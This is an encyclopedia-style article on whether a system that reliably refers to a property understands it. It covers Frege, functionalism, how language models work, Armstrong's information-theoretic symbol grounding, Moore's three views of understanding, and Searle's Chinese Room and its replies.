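# Reference and understanding in machines: whether a system that reliably refers to a property understands it

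## Reference, understanding and functional definitions

Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing or property it is about. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how reference relates to understanding. Some hold that a machine understands a property if its words or internal states reliably refer to it. Others require more, such as an ability to reason with the concept or the right kind of history. Some deny that a machine that only processes symbols understands anything.

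If a program prints the word "cat" whenever a cat is in view of its camera, and it almost never makes a mistake, does it refer to cats? Does it understand what a cat is? Neither question has a definite answer until someone specifies what is supposed to be doing the referring and what is to be understood.

### What might refer

The printed word "cat" may be what refers to cats, because English speakers have long used it for them, and it may do so here just as it does on a pet shop sign. Another candidate is a pattern of activity inside the program that arises when a cat is in view and leads to the printed word. This internal state would stay the same if an engineer replaced the label "cat" with a code number. The last candidate is the person who reads the output and uses it to talk about the animal at the door.

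According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), it is an open question whether terms refer because people use them to refer, or whether people can use terms to refer because the terms already refer.

With machines, the choice of candidate makes a practical difference. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier that assigns a picture to "class 949". To find out what the classifier picks out, one can look inside it for the image features that go with the class, or test which pictures it puts there. One can also ask what the training pictures showed and what the labellers meant, in this case strawberries. The paper also notes that "the system" may be a whole family of models, one trained model, a model with access to tools, or a model and its user together.

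### Objects, properties and senses

A name such as "Barack Obama" refers to one particular man. Other terms refer to properties, which are whatever one can attribute to things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999) gives being red and being an apple as examples. The cat program concerns the property of being a cat, which makes its success harder to check. An engineer can check whether a program tracks one particular cat by comparing its output with that cat's movements. But the property of being a cat extends to cats that nobody has photographed and kittens not yet born, so any finite test covers only some of the cases.

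Two different properties can belong to exactly the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are true of the same animals but differ in meaning. A program that flagged exactly these animals would produce the same list whichever of the two properties it was meant to detect.

The German logician Gottlob Frege dealt with a similar problem about names in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for the planet Venus. Anyone can know without looking at the sky that the morning star is the morning star, but astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star. If the meaning of an expression were only the thing it stands for, the two statements would mean the same. Frege therefore distinguished an expression's reference (the thing it stands for) from its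 sense (the way it presents that thing). A person who does not know that the two are one planet can rationally believe that the evening star is shining without believing that the morning star is. Anyone who explains understanding by reference alone must either do without sense or recover it from the pattern of what a system picks out and when.

Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts, words and pictures intentionality. Beliefs, fears and hopes have it as much as intentions do. It is an odd relation because what something is about need not exist. People can admire Sherlock Holmes although he does not exist, whereas Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if he existed. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. On his view, a machine state that was about cats in its own right would be a mental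 state, so it matters a good deal whether the aboutness belongs to the machine or comes from the people who built it and read its output.

### What might be understood

A Japanese vet may understand cats very well without understanding the English word "cat". Understanding a word means being competent with its meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls this linguistic understanding and distinguishes it from the kinds that theorists of knowledge mostly study. These include understanding why something is so, such as why a house burnt down, and understanding a subject, such as feline biology or the American Civil War. Understanding a property falls somewhere between understanding a word and understanding a subject. It seems to involve being able to tell which things have the property, and perhaps also knowing what having it amounts to.

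Explanatory understanding is a grasp of how things are connected that lets someone say why things happen and what would happen if they were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate which changes in one part will affect the others. The philosopher James Woodward ties this grasp to the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. It can be pictured as a map of variables joined by arrows, where the person who understands can change one value and work out which others change with it. Such understanding comes in degrees, and a student who has memorised facts from a textbook may have hardly any.

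Some philosophers disagree over how special this ability is. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, among others, think that understanding brings abilities that simple belief does not, such as applying what one has grasped to new cases. Emily Sullivan replies that ordinary knowledge already requires ability, because a person knows that a traffic light is red only if she would also have got the colour right had it been different. The cat program has roughly this modest kind of ability, since it would have printed nothing if the animal had been a dog, but it cannot answer a question about why the kittens of two cats are cats.

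De Regt also separated understanding from the feeling of understanding, which he argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that many people wrongly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle. If the feeling is a poor guide, it is natural to look for a definition based on what the person or system can do.

### What makes a definition functional

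A functional account defines a mental or semantic notion by what causes a state, what the state causes, and how the system uses it. Many ordinary objects are also defined by what they do. A thermostat, for example, is any device that switches the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, whether it uses a bending metal strip or a chip. Diamonds are instead defined by their composition and structure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains. A diamond is a carbon crystal with a certain lattice structure, so cubic zirconia would not be diamond even if it were just as hard and clear.

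Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. A deliberately simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) treats pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this account, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether the state consists of nerve activity or something in silicon.

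The definition mentions belief and desire, which need definitions of their own, so it threatens to run in a circle. David Lewis showed in 1972, with a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey, how to define all the states at once. One writes down the whole theory, replaces every mental term with a variable, and asserts that there are states related in that way:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z and w, and x tends to cause wincing or moaning)

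The formula no longer contains any mental words, and a creature has the mental states it defines if some set of the creature's internal states fits the formula.

Functionalism defines a mental state partly by its links to other internal states, whereas behaviourism equates it with a tendency to behave in a certain way. The links matter because a belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with desires. A man who believes that it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet.

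The same approach can serve as a theory of what a state is about. On a functional account of content, a state has the content "tree" because it plays a certain role in relation to trees. A state of the cat program would then be about cats if, for example, cats cause it and it leads to outputs that are appropriate when a cat is present. Some critics, including John Searle, reject the whole approach. Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment describes a man who produces the right answers in Chinese by following rules but understands none of them.

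### How a language model works

Much of the present dispute concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives a simplified example in which "the cat sat on the mat" becomes six tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of simple computing units. Each layer mixes information from other tokens into each vector, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the context. As a result, "play" ends up with a different vector in "the children play" than in "theatrical play". The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. It produces text by selecting a token according to these probabilities,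 adding it to the sequence and repeating the process.

Developers train a language model in two stages, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls pretraining and posttraining. In pretraining, they run the model on a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjust its weights to improve its predictions of the next token. In posttraining, they train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions and favours helpful, honest and harmless replies. Schüle thinks this kind of feedback training leaves the model's core semantic capabilities largely unaffected. Millière and Buckner hold that posttraining optimises the model for functions beyond predicting text. A model trained only on text has never received an image of a cat, although many current models also take images.

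Researchers also study a model's internal activity. A feature is a direction in that activity that responds to one recognisable thing or property, such as mentions of cats. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activity. For example, to test whether a model registers that the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, they record the model's activity on many sentences for which they know the answer, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A high score means that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers erase the information from the activity and check whether the model starts to produce verbs that do not agree with their subjects.

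### The referential-success criterion

The view at the centre of the dispute is a conditional:

> If a system reliably refers to a property, meaning it picks the property out correctly across a stated range of situations, then it understands that property.

Whether a system meets the condition depends on the range of situations considered. A program that makes no mistakes on daylight photographs of household pets may fail on drawings or at night, in which case it meets the condition only for daylight photographs. One formal version replaces "picks out" with a requirement that an internal variable predict the property well within a given set of environments. The criterion states only a sufficient condition for understanding, so it does not imply that a person who has read widely about viruses but cannot pick one out under a microscope fails to understand what a virus is.

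The claim that a system understands a property if it reliably refers to it can be read in two ways. Reliable reference might constitute understanding, or it might be good evidence of it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and is right on 83% of the test items. EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt² and is right on 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. A scientist who thinks that test performance constitutes understanding will rank LOOK-UP higher, while one who treats performance as evidence of understanding may prefer EQUATION because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. The choice of test also matters, because LOOK-UP fails on any time that is missing from its table.

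The conditional combines two claims, and a critic can accept one and reject the other. One is that picking a property out reliably is enough for referring to it. The other is that referring to it reliably is enough for understanding it. The views divide over three questions:

- **What fixes which property a system refers to?** Candidates include the situations in which a state occurs, the task for which evolution or training selected it, the history of the word, and the part that the state plays in reasoning.
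- **Can referring and understanding come apart?** Someone who overhears the word "quark" and asks what a quark is seems to have asked about quarks while understanding next to nothing about them. It is disputed whether that counts as the reliable reference that the criterion requires, and whether a machine could be in the same position.
- **How much of the dispute is about the word "understanding"?** Two people might agree on everything the cat program does, on its inner workings and on how it came to have them, and still disagree over whether it understands what a cat is. They may then be disagreeing about a fact, or only about how to use the word.

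## The view that reliable reference is enough for understanding

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave the referential-success criterion a compact form in 2018. He thought that philosophers had spent too long on how symbols could ever connect with the world, and too little on whether a particular symbol connects well with a particular thing. His definition, from *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), comes to this:

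> A variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a property x, within a set of environments E, if and only if anyone who knows X can predict x well in those environments.

For the cat program, X might be the internal state that leads it to print the word, and x might be the presence of a cat. An environment is a kind of situation the agent might be in, such as a lit kitchen or a snowy garden at night.

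Armstrong includes E because arguments about understanding usually follow a pattern. Someone who credits a system with a symbol for x is nearly always thinking of a situation where the symbol works. An opponent then describes another situation, in which X does not match x, and concludes that the system never really understood x. Armstrong infers that people often demonstrate a lack of understanding by pointing to errors. Errors can be tested for, so he recommends keeping track of the environments in which they occur.

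Strictly, the definition covers only what X is a symbol for. The step from reference to understanding depends on the remark about errors, and a critic can dispute that step. Even if every error shows some lack of understanding, it does not follow that a system without errors understands. That conclusion also requires that any lack of understanding would produce an error in some situation. Several rival views deny this premise, but if it is true, a system that made no errors in any situation would understand completely.

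### Measuring how well X predicts x

Armstrong suggests two measures from information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication. Both start from entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(x|X) is the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information I(X;x) is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty:

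I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply the same formula to language models. Here x is a word's grammatical property, such as being a noun or a verb, and X is the model's internal vector for that word. A good symbol has high mutual information with its property, so the property has little conditional entropy given the symbol.

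Armstrong's example is a neural network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its trainer may think it classifies animals when it has really learned to tell black from white. Suppose it prints "cat" for every black animal and "dog" for every white one. The table shows how much information its output carries in three collections of 100 animals.

| Black cats | White cats | Black dogs | White dogs | Bits about "cat" | Bits about "black" |
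|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

The network is the same for every collection. Half the animals in each collection are cats, so the uncertainty about "cat" always starts at 1 bit. When all the cats are black and all the dogs are white, the output removes all of that uncertainty. With five white cats and five black dogs, 45 of the 50 animals labelled "cat" are cats, and 45 of the 50 labelled "dog" are dogs, so someone who knows the output can be 90% sure of the animal. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the output carries about 0.53 bits. With 25 white cats and 25 black dogs, an animal labelled "cat" is as likely to be a dog as a cat, so the output carries no information about "cat", though it still carries 1 bit about "black".

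Mutual information does not depend on whether the labels are correct. If a network printed "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, its output would still carry a full bit about "cat", because anyone who knew of the swap could predict the animal perfectly. Predicting a property is therefore a weaker requirement than picking it out correctly. Prediction also does not explain how a state could be wrong about what it represents, which philosophers call the problem of misrepresentation.

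### Harder and harder environments

The post then compares three agents that track the temperature around them. The first is a thermostat, whose variable is the current in a wire from its thermometer. The second is a person who badly wants to report the right temperature and may use instruments. The third is an imagined superintelligent robot with the same aim. Armstrong sets aside the human feeling of being hot, which predicts temperature poorly in almost every setting because fever or anger can alter it.

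In a controlled laboratory, all three variables follow the temperature. In ordinary surroundings, the thermostat's variable can stop following it. Someone may replace the wire or leave the thermometer in the sun, where a person or the robot would move it into the shade. Across these situations, the thermostat's variable predicts the current in the wire much better than it predicts the temperature, so Armstrong concludes that the thermostat really measures current. He thinks this is what Searle gets right when he denies that thermostats have beliefs about temperature.

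Armstrong then adds adversaries who try to fool the agents. A rather dim one defeats the thermostat completely, but the person generally protects the measurement. A very intelligent one defeats the person as well, but not the robot. Armstrong takes the "no free lunch" theorems to imply that every computable agent does badly in some environments, so even the robot fails somewhere.

Armstrong grants that people then "perhaps" fail to understand temperature, but he notes that a deceived person could correct the mistake if given the right information, whereas no information would make the thermostat behave correctly. The definition does not mention this ability. A defender can include it by widening E to cover situations in which the agent receives a correction, since the person's variable recovers in those situations and the thermostat's does not.

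Armstrong later preferred an example about burglary, because people are good at noticing other people and poor at judging temperature. In this example, x is whether anyone is inside a greenhouse that started empty. *Connecting the good regulator theorem with semantics and symbol grounding* (2021) returns to the example. The simplest detector is an alarm triggered when the door breaks a circuit. It misses a burglar who climbs through a window and sounds when the wind blows the door open, so its state predicts the state of the circuit far better than it predicts the presence of an intruder. A heat-sensing camera does better, although a burglar can blind it with paint and a bear may set it off. A human guard is harder to fool, a rich and dedicated human is harder still, and a superintelligent robot is the hardest.

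Each detector in this series works in many more environments than the one before, but fails in some where the earlier one works. A burglar who paints over the camera's lens and then walks in through the door evades the camera but sets off the alarm. A burglar disguised as a table might get past the guard but not the camera.

On this account, understanding varies in degree with how well X predicts x, and in range with how many environments the prediction holds in. Judging whether a system understands therefore requires specifying how good the prediction must be and in which situations. Still, it is often easy to compare systems. For example, the guard understands "intruder" better than the door alarm does, even though the alarm occasionally does better.

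### The case for the criterion

Under this criterion, experiments can help resolve disputes about minds. If two people disagree over whether the camera has a symbol for "intruder" or only for "warm thing of human size", they can test how it responds to a bear. The criterion also allows for partial understanding, which people ordinarily recognise in students and apprentices. It applies the same standard to humans and machines, whether the agent is made of cells or silicon. The very intelligent adversary exposes a limit in human understanding by the same kind of test that exposes the thermostat's limits.

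The psychologist Marius Usher had proposed a similar theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), on which a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. Brain research lends the approach some support. In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that cognitive neuroscientists already use such a theory without stating it. On this theory, a neural state represents whatever item in the environment it shares the most mutual information with. Heemskerk adds that researchers need some idea of what the state is for to narrow down the candidates.

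Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, describes a case where brain cells' present responses seem the right guide to what they represent. Experimenters trained monkeys extensively to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and some brain cells came to respond to cats. When the experimenters changed the task, some of these cells began to respond to long-legged animals. Usher thinks it natural to say that the cells now represent long-legged animals, regardless of their history.

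Another argument is that a system needs a model of its environment to refer reliably. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, two researchers in cybernetics, claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Armstrong loosens this to the claim that any decent regulator must include a model. To keep track of clever intruders, the robot has to represent the many ways they might try to deceive it. If so, any system that is reliable across hard environments must model them in some depth. However, the looser claim is not a theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the original result does not generalise easily. They prove a related result for embodied agents. How much of a model reliability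 requires probably depends on the task and on what one counts as a model.

### Moore's three views of understanding

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, accepts that reliability matters but doubts that it is enough. The paper distinguishes three views of what it is to understand human language:

- **Understanding as mapping.** To understand is to connect linguistic forms with their meanings, by a mapping that is absolute. People who hold this view often think that humans have special access to it, so that a strict barrier separates human from machine understanding.
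- **Understanding as reliability.** To understand is to respond to stimuli in the ways that other agents expect. What goes on inside does not matter, so in the extreme case a huge table that paired every possible input with a sensible reply would understand.
- **Understanding as representation.** To understand is to form, when prompted, an internal representation similar enough to the one that the speaker intended.

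Moore holds that reliability is necessary for understanding, that the right kind of representation is sufficient, and that mapping is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone who blurts out the correct answer without thinking has responded reliably, at least this once, but has not understood the question. A thermostat represents temperature, but differently from the way a person does.

People do well at judging each other's understanding by reliability alone. In Moore's example, Alisha texts Bowen that she is unhappy, and he asks why. She can tell that he understood without looking inside his head. Moore says this works because people assume that others represent things much as they do, and until recently they rarely met anything but other people that could answer them. This assumption no longer holds with a chatbot. Its good replies may come from different internal tendencies, which could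 lead it to make unfamiliar mistakes later, so "we may need to look inside".

This objection to Armstrong is weaker than it looks, because his X is already an internal variable and a wider E would reveal unfamiliar mistakes. Moore wants to look inside the machine partly because nobody can test every situation, and knowing the mechanism helps to predict what will happen in the untested ones. The two disagree in principle about a machine that tracks a property flawlessly everywhere by means unlike any human's. Such a machine would understand the property by Armstrong's criterion but fail Moore's condition of similarity, although Moore applies that condition only to understanding human language and leaves room for other kinds of understanding.

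### Properties that always occur together

If every cat in E is black and every black thing in E is a cat, the classifier's output predicts both properties equally well. In Usher's theory, a symbol refers to the single property with which it has the highest mutual information, but here two properties tie. Armstrong allows a variable to be a symbol for several things at once. He argues that asking which property the output is a symbol for has no real meaning in the training environment, where "cat", "black" and a mixture of the two are equally good labels. Only an example with one property and not the other, such as a white cat or a black dog, can separate them.

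The philosopher W. V. Quine posed a famous puzzle about properties that are harder to separate. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. A translator might render this as "rabbit", "a storm is coming tonight", or "undetached rabbit-part". Armstrong treats these as hypotheses about the internal state that becomes active when the speaker says the word. Enough observations of rabbits and storms will show which of the two the state predicts better. Ordinary observations can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit-parts, because wherever one is present, so is the other. Armstrong concludes that these two translations are synonymous within the speaker's normal surroundings. In a bizarre situation, one might apply without the other, but then nobody could tell whether the speaker had meant that one all along or was extending the word to a new case.

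He does offer ways to go further. If the speaker has separate internal variables for "part of an animal" and "undetached", an investigator could check whether they become active along with "gavagai". Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, adds that relations between symbols are evidence of what they stand for. If the speaker has a second word, "snark", that probably means fur, and expects snark wherever there is gavagai, then "gavagai" is more likely to mean a rabbit than a cooked meal.

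These answers work best where something could in practice have one property without the other. They work less well for "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are true of the same animals, although a biologist can understand one without understanding the other. Armstrong can explain the difference by the other symbols that become active, such as those for blood or urine, but he then relies on connections inside the agent that his definition does not mention. A similar problem arises with a parrot that says "red" when it sees red things but can do nothing else with the word.

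### The choice of environments

The definition leaves open who decides which environments belong in E. Almost any system passes if E is narrow enough, as the thermostat does in the laboratory, but no system passes if E contains every possible environment, not even the superintelligent robot. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore agree on all the measurements and each choose an E that supports their own view.

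A list of situations is not enough either, because one must also specify how often each occurs. The collection with 45 black cats and the one with 25 of every kind contain the same four sorts of animal, yet the output carries 0.53 bits about "cat" in the first and none in the second. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, make a similar objection to theories such as Usher's. They imagine a predator with a warning signal that fires for 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, harmless insects that look like bees. Among 40 bees and 60 droneflies, the signal fires for 24 bees and 36 droneflies, so when it fires, the insect is more likely to be a dronefly. With 60 bees and 40 droneflies, it is more likely to be a bee. Artiga and Sebastián find it absurd that what an animal represents should depend on how many bees are around.

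Usher replies to such worries by comparing candidates in a neutral context, on the assumption that situations favouring one candidate balance out those favouring another. For the classifier, the collection with 25 animals of each kind is a neutral context, and there the network counts as detecting blackness, which is intuitively right. For the greenhouse, Armstrong suggests a more general weighting that gives simpler environments a higher starting probability than complicated ones and then adjusts the probabilities to fit what is known about the actual world. He would bet that the five detectors would then rank in the expected order. This makes the choice of situations less arbitrary, but some choice remains, because people who need the system for different purposes will reasonably care about different situations.

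A property may also have no clear boundaries in some environments. Armstrong's example is "natural". An oak tree is natural and an aircraft carrier is not, but it is unclear whether the word applies to a cow that human activity has bred by accident. He argues that failing to apply a concept where it makes no sense is not really a failure to understand it, so a tester should first check that x is well defined in E. His later work concerns how to extend concepts to such cases. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of "mass" after the discovery of special relativity.

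Every test samples only a few environments, so the choice of environments matters in practice. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that small samples work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no human who misunderstands the concept could answer them all correctly. A keystone is a valid test for a language model if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

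Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use the concepts they defined, drawing 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, where guessing would have got half wrong, and they failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. A correct definition was therefore not the strong evidence of ability to use a concept that it would be for a person. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about later models, but the reasoning about tests applies to any system whose mistakes might not follow the human pattern.

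### Who does the predicting

Armstrong's definition requires that someone who knows X can predict x. That person must know which values of X go with which values of x, and someone must be able to recognise x independently to check the prediction. The critic suspects that this observer understands and the agent does not.

Armstrong's 2020 post imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, the undeciphered script of ancient Crete. Modern readers cannot use it, but a short bilingual text would let them recover all its information about the world. By contrast, a key that turned a random string of the same length into an encyclopaedia would have to contain the encyclopaedia's facts itself. The size of the key therefore indicates whether the information was in the text or came from the reader. By this standard, the guard's internal state does carry information about intruders, because the key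 to it is very short.

The same post also makes the observer an explicit part of the definition. Armstrong no longer refers to features of the world, because the world may contain no sharply defined property of, say, being human. Instead, an agent B judges whether the symbols of another agent, A, are well grounded. B counts one of A's symbols as perfectly grounded if, whatever B has experienced, B's estimate of that symbol's value matches B's estimate of the corresponding feature in B's own terms. In practice, grounding is partial. For example, if the feature is the number of people in a room, B should trust A's estimate when A is in the room and B is outside, but not when their positions are reversed.

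Armstrong accepts the odd consequence that an observer can count a symbol as well grounded in a system that has no such symbol. Suppose that A feels fear and disgust together only when cold. B may combine the two feelings into one symbol, "cold", and use it successfully to predict the temperature. A's "cold" is then well grounded by B's standard, although A has no such symbol. This hardly matters to someone who wants to predict A, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what A understands, because B has credited A with a concept that A lacks.

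Correlations like the one between X and x are too common to be enough for understanding. A tree's rings predict its age, but nobody thinks the tree understands how old it is. This is a problem for a defender who goes back to the 2018 version and says that the correlation exists whether or not anyone uses it. Artiga and Sebastián argue from how common such correlations are that information alone cannot explain why some states are representations and others are not. Armstrong's definition excludes the tree only because it applies only to variables inside an agent, so the notion of an agent has to supply what correlation lacks.

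### Where the variables come from

The definition also takes X and x as given, and Armstrong addresses this in *Finding the variables* (2019). If x can be defined freely enough, any internal variable will predict some external one. Suppose there is a waterfall near the greenhouse. One could list every state the water was in when the guard believed there was an intruder, and define x as the waterfall's being in one of those states. The guard's belief would then predict x perfectly. Armstrong, who adapts the argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replies that the prediction succeeds only because of how x was defined. He therefore requires that x have a simple definition that makes sense without any knowledge of X.

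These conditions also help with another objection from Artiga and Sebastián. A brain state that responds to faces will usually correlate even better with earlier activity in the visual system, which suggests that it represents this activity and not faces. Armstrong similarly concluded that the thermostat measured the current in its wire. That current is simple to describe without mentioning the thermostat's reading. A person's estimate of the temperature does not merely measure nerve signals, because those signals have no such simple description. A person can learn the temperature from skin, a thermometer, frost on a window or a friend's remark, and the resulting nerve signals may have nothing in common except that they lead to the same estimate. A definition that lists them all would be long and would depend on X. The objection still holds where a single, easily described signal feeds the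 state, as in a simple reflex.

The freedom to choose X also causes a problem. According to the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information but never add any. Pimentel and colleagues use this result to show that a language model's internal vectors contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Likewise, the raw camera image carries at least as much information about cats as any state the cat program computes from it. If the best symbol were the variable with the most information, it would be the raw image. Armstrong similarly argues that a superintelligence with access to all of a person's sensory input could work out the temperature far better than the person can.

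His answer is that an investigator must choose X on other grounds before measuring how well it predicts x. In an ordinary program, the investigator can use the variables that the programmer named. In a person, the investigator can look for the brain activity that occurs when someone hears the question "are you feeling hot?" and answers yes. He warns that the method is meant for investigation and fails if one adjusts X or x to improve the correlation.

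Neural networks make this rule hard to follow because nobody has named their internal variables. Researchers usually look for them by training probes to predict the property from the network's activity. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a measure of information and recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. Under Armstrong's rule, a high score from such a probe does not establish that the network has a symbol for the property.

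## The view that processing symbols is not enough for understanding

Armstrong's thermostat fails to grasp temperature because it makes mistakes, but other philosophers and scientists think a machine could make no mistakes and still understand nothing. Some of them deny that the machine's symbols refer to anything. If they are right, the referential-success criterion may still be true, but a machine does not meet it just because its symbols closely match a property. Others grant that a system can refer to a property but deny that this is enough for understanding the property, which would make the criterion false.

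### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could use stored information about restaurants to infer that he did not eat the hamburger, even though this isn't in the story. Some enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this conclusion by imagining himself working the way the program does.

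Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to match symbols with other symbols by their shape alone, and hands out the ones the rules specify. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English ones.

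The argument runs as follows:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, put the point more generally. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they handle symbols only by their shapes. Minds have semantics, because thoughts are about things. Syntax neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. The argument depends mainly on the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Searle offered the Chinese room as a demonstration of this claim and also called it a logical truth.

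Searle objected only to the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding, whatever machine runs it. He thought that brains are machines that think, and he left open whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials. But he saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to make anyone wet.

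Searle also applied his Chinese room argument to neural networks, which include language models. He imagined a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of part of the network. None of them understands Chinese, and one person working alone could carry out the same computation step by step.

Searle denies both that the computer understands its symbols and that the symbols refer to anything. In his view they "don't symbolize anything", and any meaning they seem to have is in the minds of the programmers and users.

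### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the system made up of him, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. A critic may say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

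The memorising argument does not settle whether the system understands Chinese. In one of Searle's own examples, the man hands out symbols that mean "My favourite is blue", but his real favourite may be red. If anyone there prefers blue, it is not the man, so his ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about whether anything else in the system understands it. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, compares the man to a computer's processor, which nobody expects to understand what the whole machine is doing. Still, Searle was right that the systems reply offers no positive reason to think that the system understands. It shows only that his conclusion does not follow from the man's ignorance.

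The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, which causally connect its symbols to the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He knows none of this and learns no Chinese.

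This version is more relevant to the criterion than the original room, which has no contact with hamburgers. Suppose a certain squiggle arrives whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera, and hardly ever otherwise. Anyone who knew the squiggle had arrived could predict that a hamburger was there, so by Armstrong's definition the squiggle is a symbol for hamburgers. Searle says it does not refer to them, because the man does not know what it stands for. But Armstrong's definition concerns a variable inside the robot, and the man's ignorance is again weak evidence about the robot.

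Searle later gave another reason, that formal symbols allow any number of interpretations, so none of them belongs to the symbols themselves. The man in the room might interpret the symbols as chess moves, and someone looking in through the window might read them as stock market predictions. This argument is much less persuasive for the robot, because the squiggle arrives with hamburgers, not with events in a chess game. Even in the room, a key that turned a long Chinese conversation into a sensible game of chess would probably have to contain most of the game itself, just as Armstrong's key for a random string would have to contain the encyclopaedia.

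### Rapaport's case for syntax

Rapaport goes further and argues that syntax can suffice for semantics. People usually think of semantics as relations between symbols and things in the world. Suppose a system has internal representations of the symbols, the things, and which symbol goes with which thing. These representations all belong to a single set, and relations within a single set count as syntax. The system could then handle meaning entirely by manipulating its own internal states.

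Rapaport thinks that people understand by processing symbols, because everything a brain receives from the world takes the form of nerve activity. Searle objected that a robot's camera supplies only more symbols. Rapaport replies that symbols are all any mind gets, so they must be enough for understanding.

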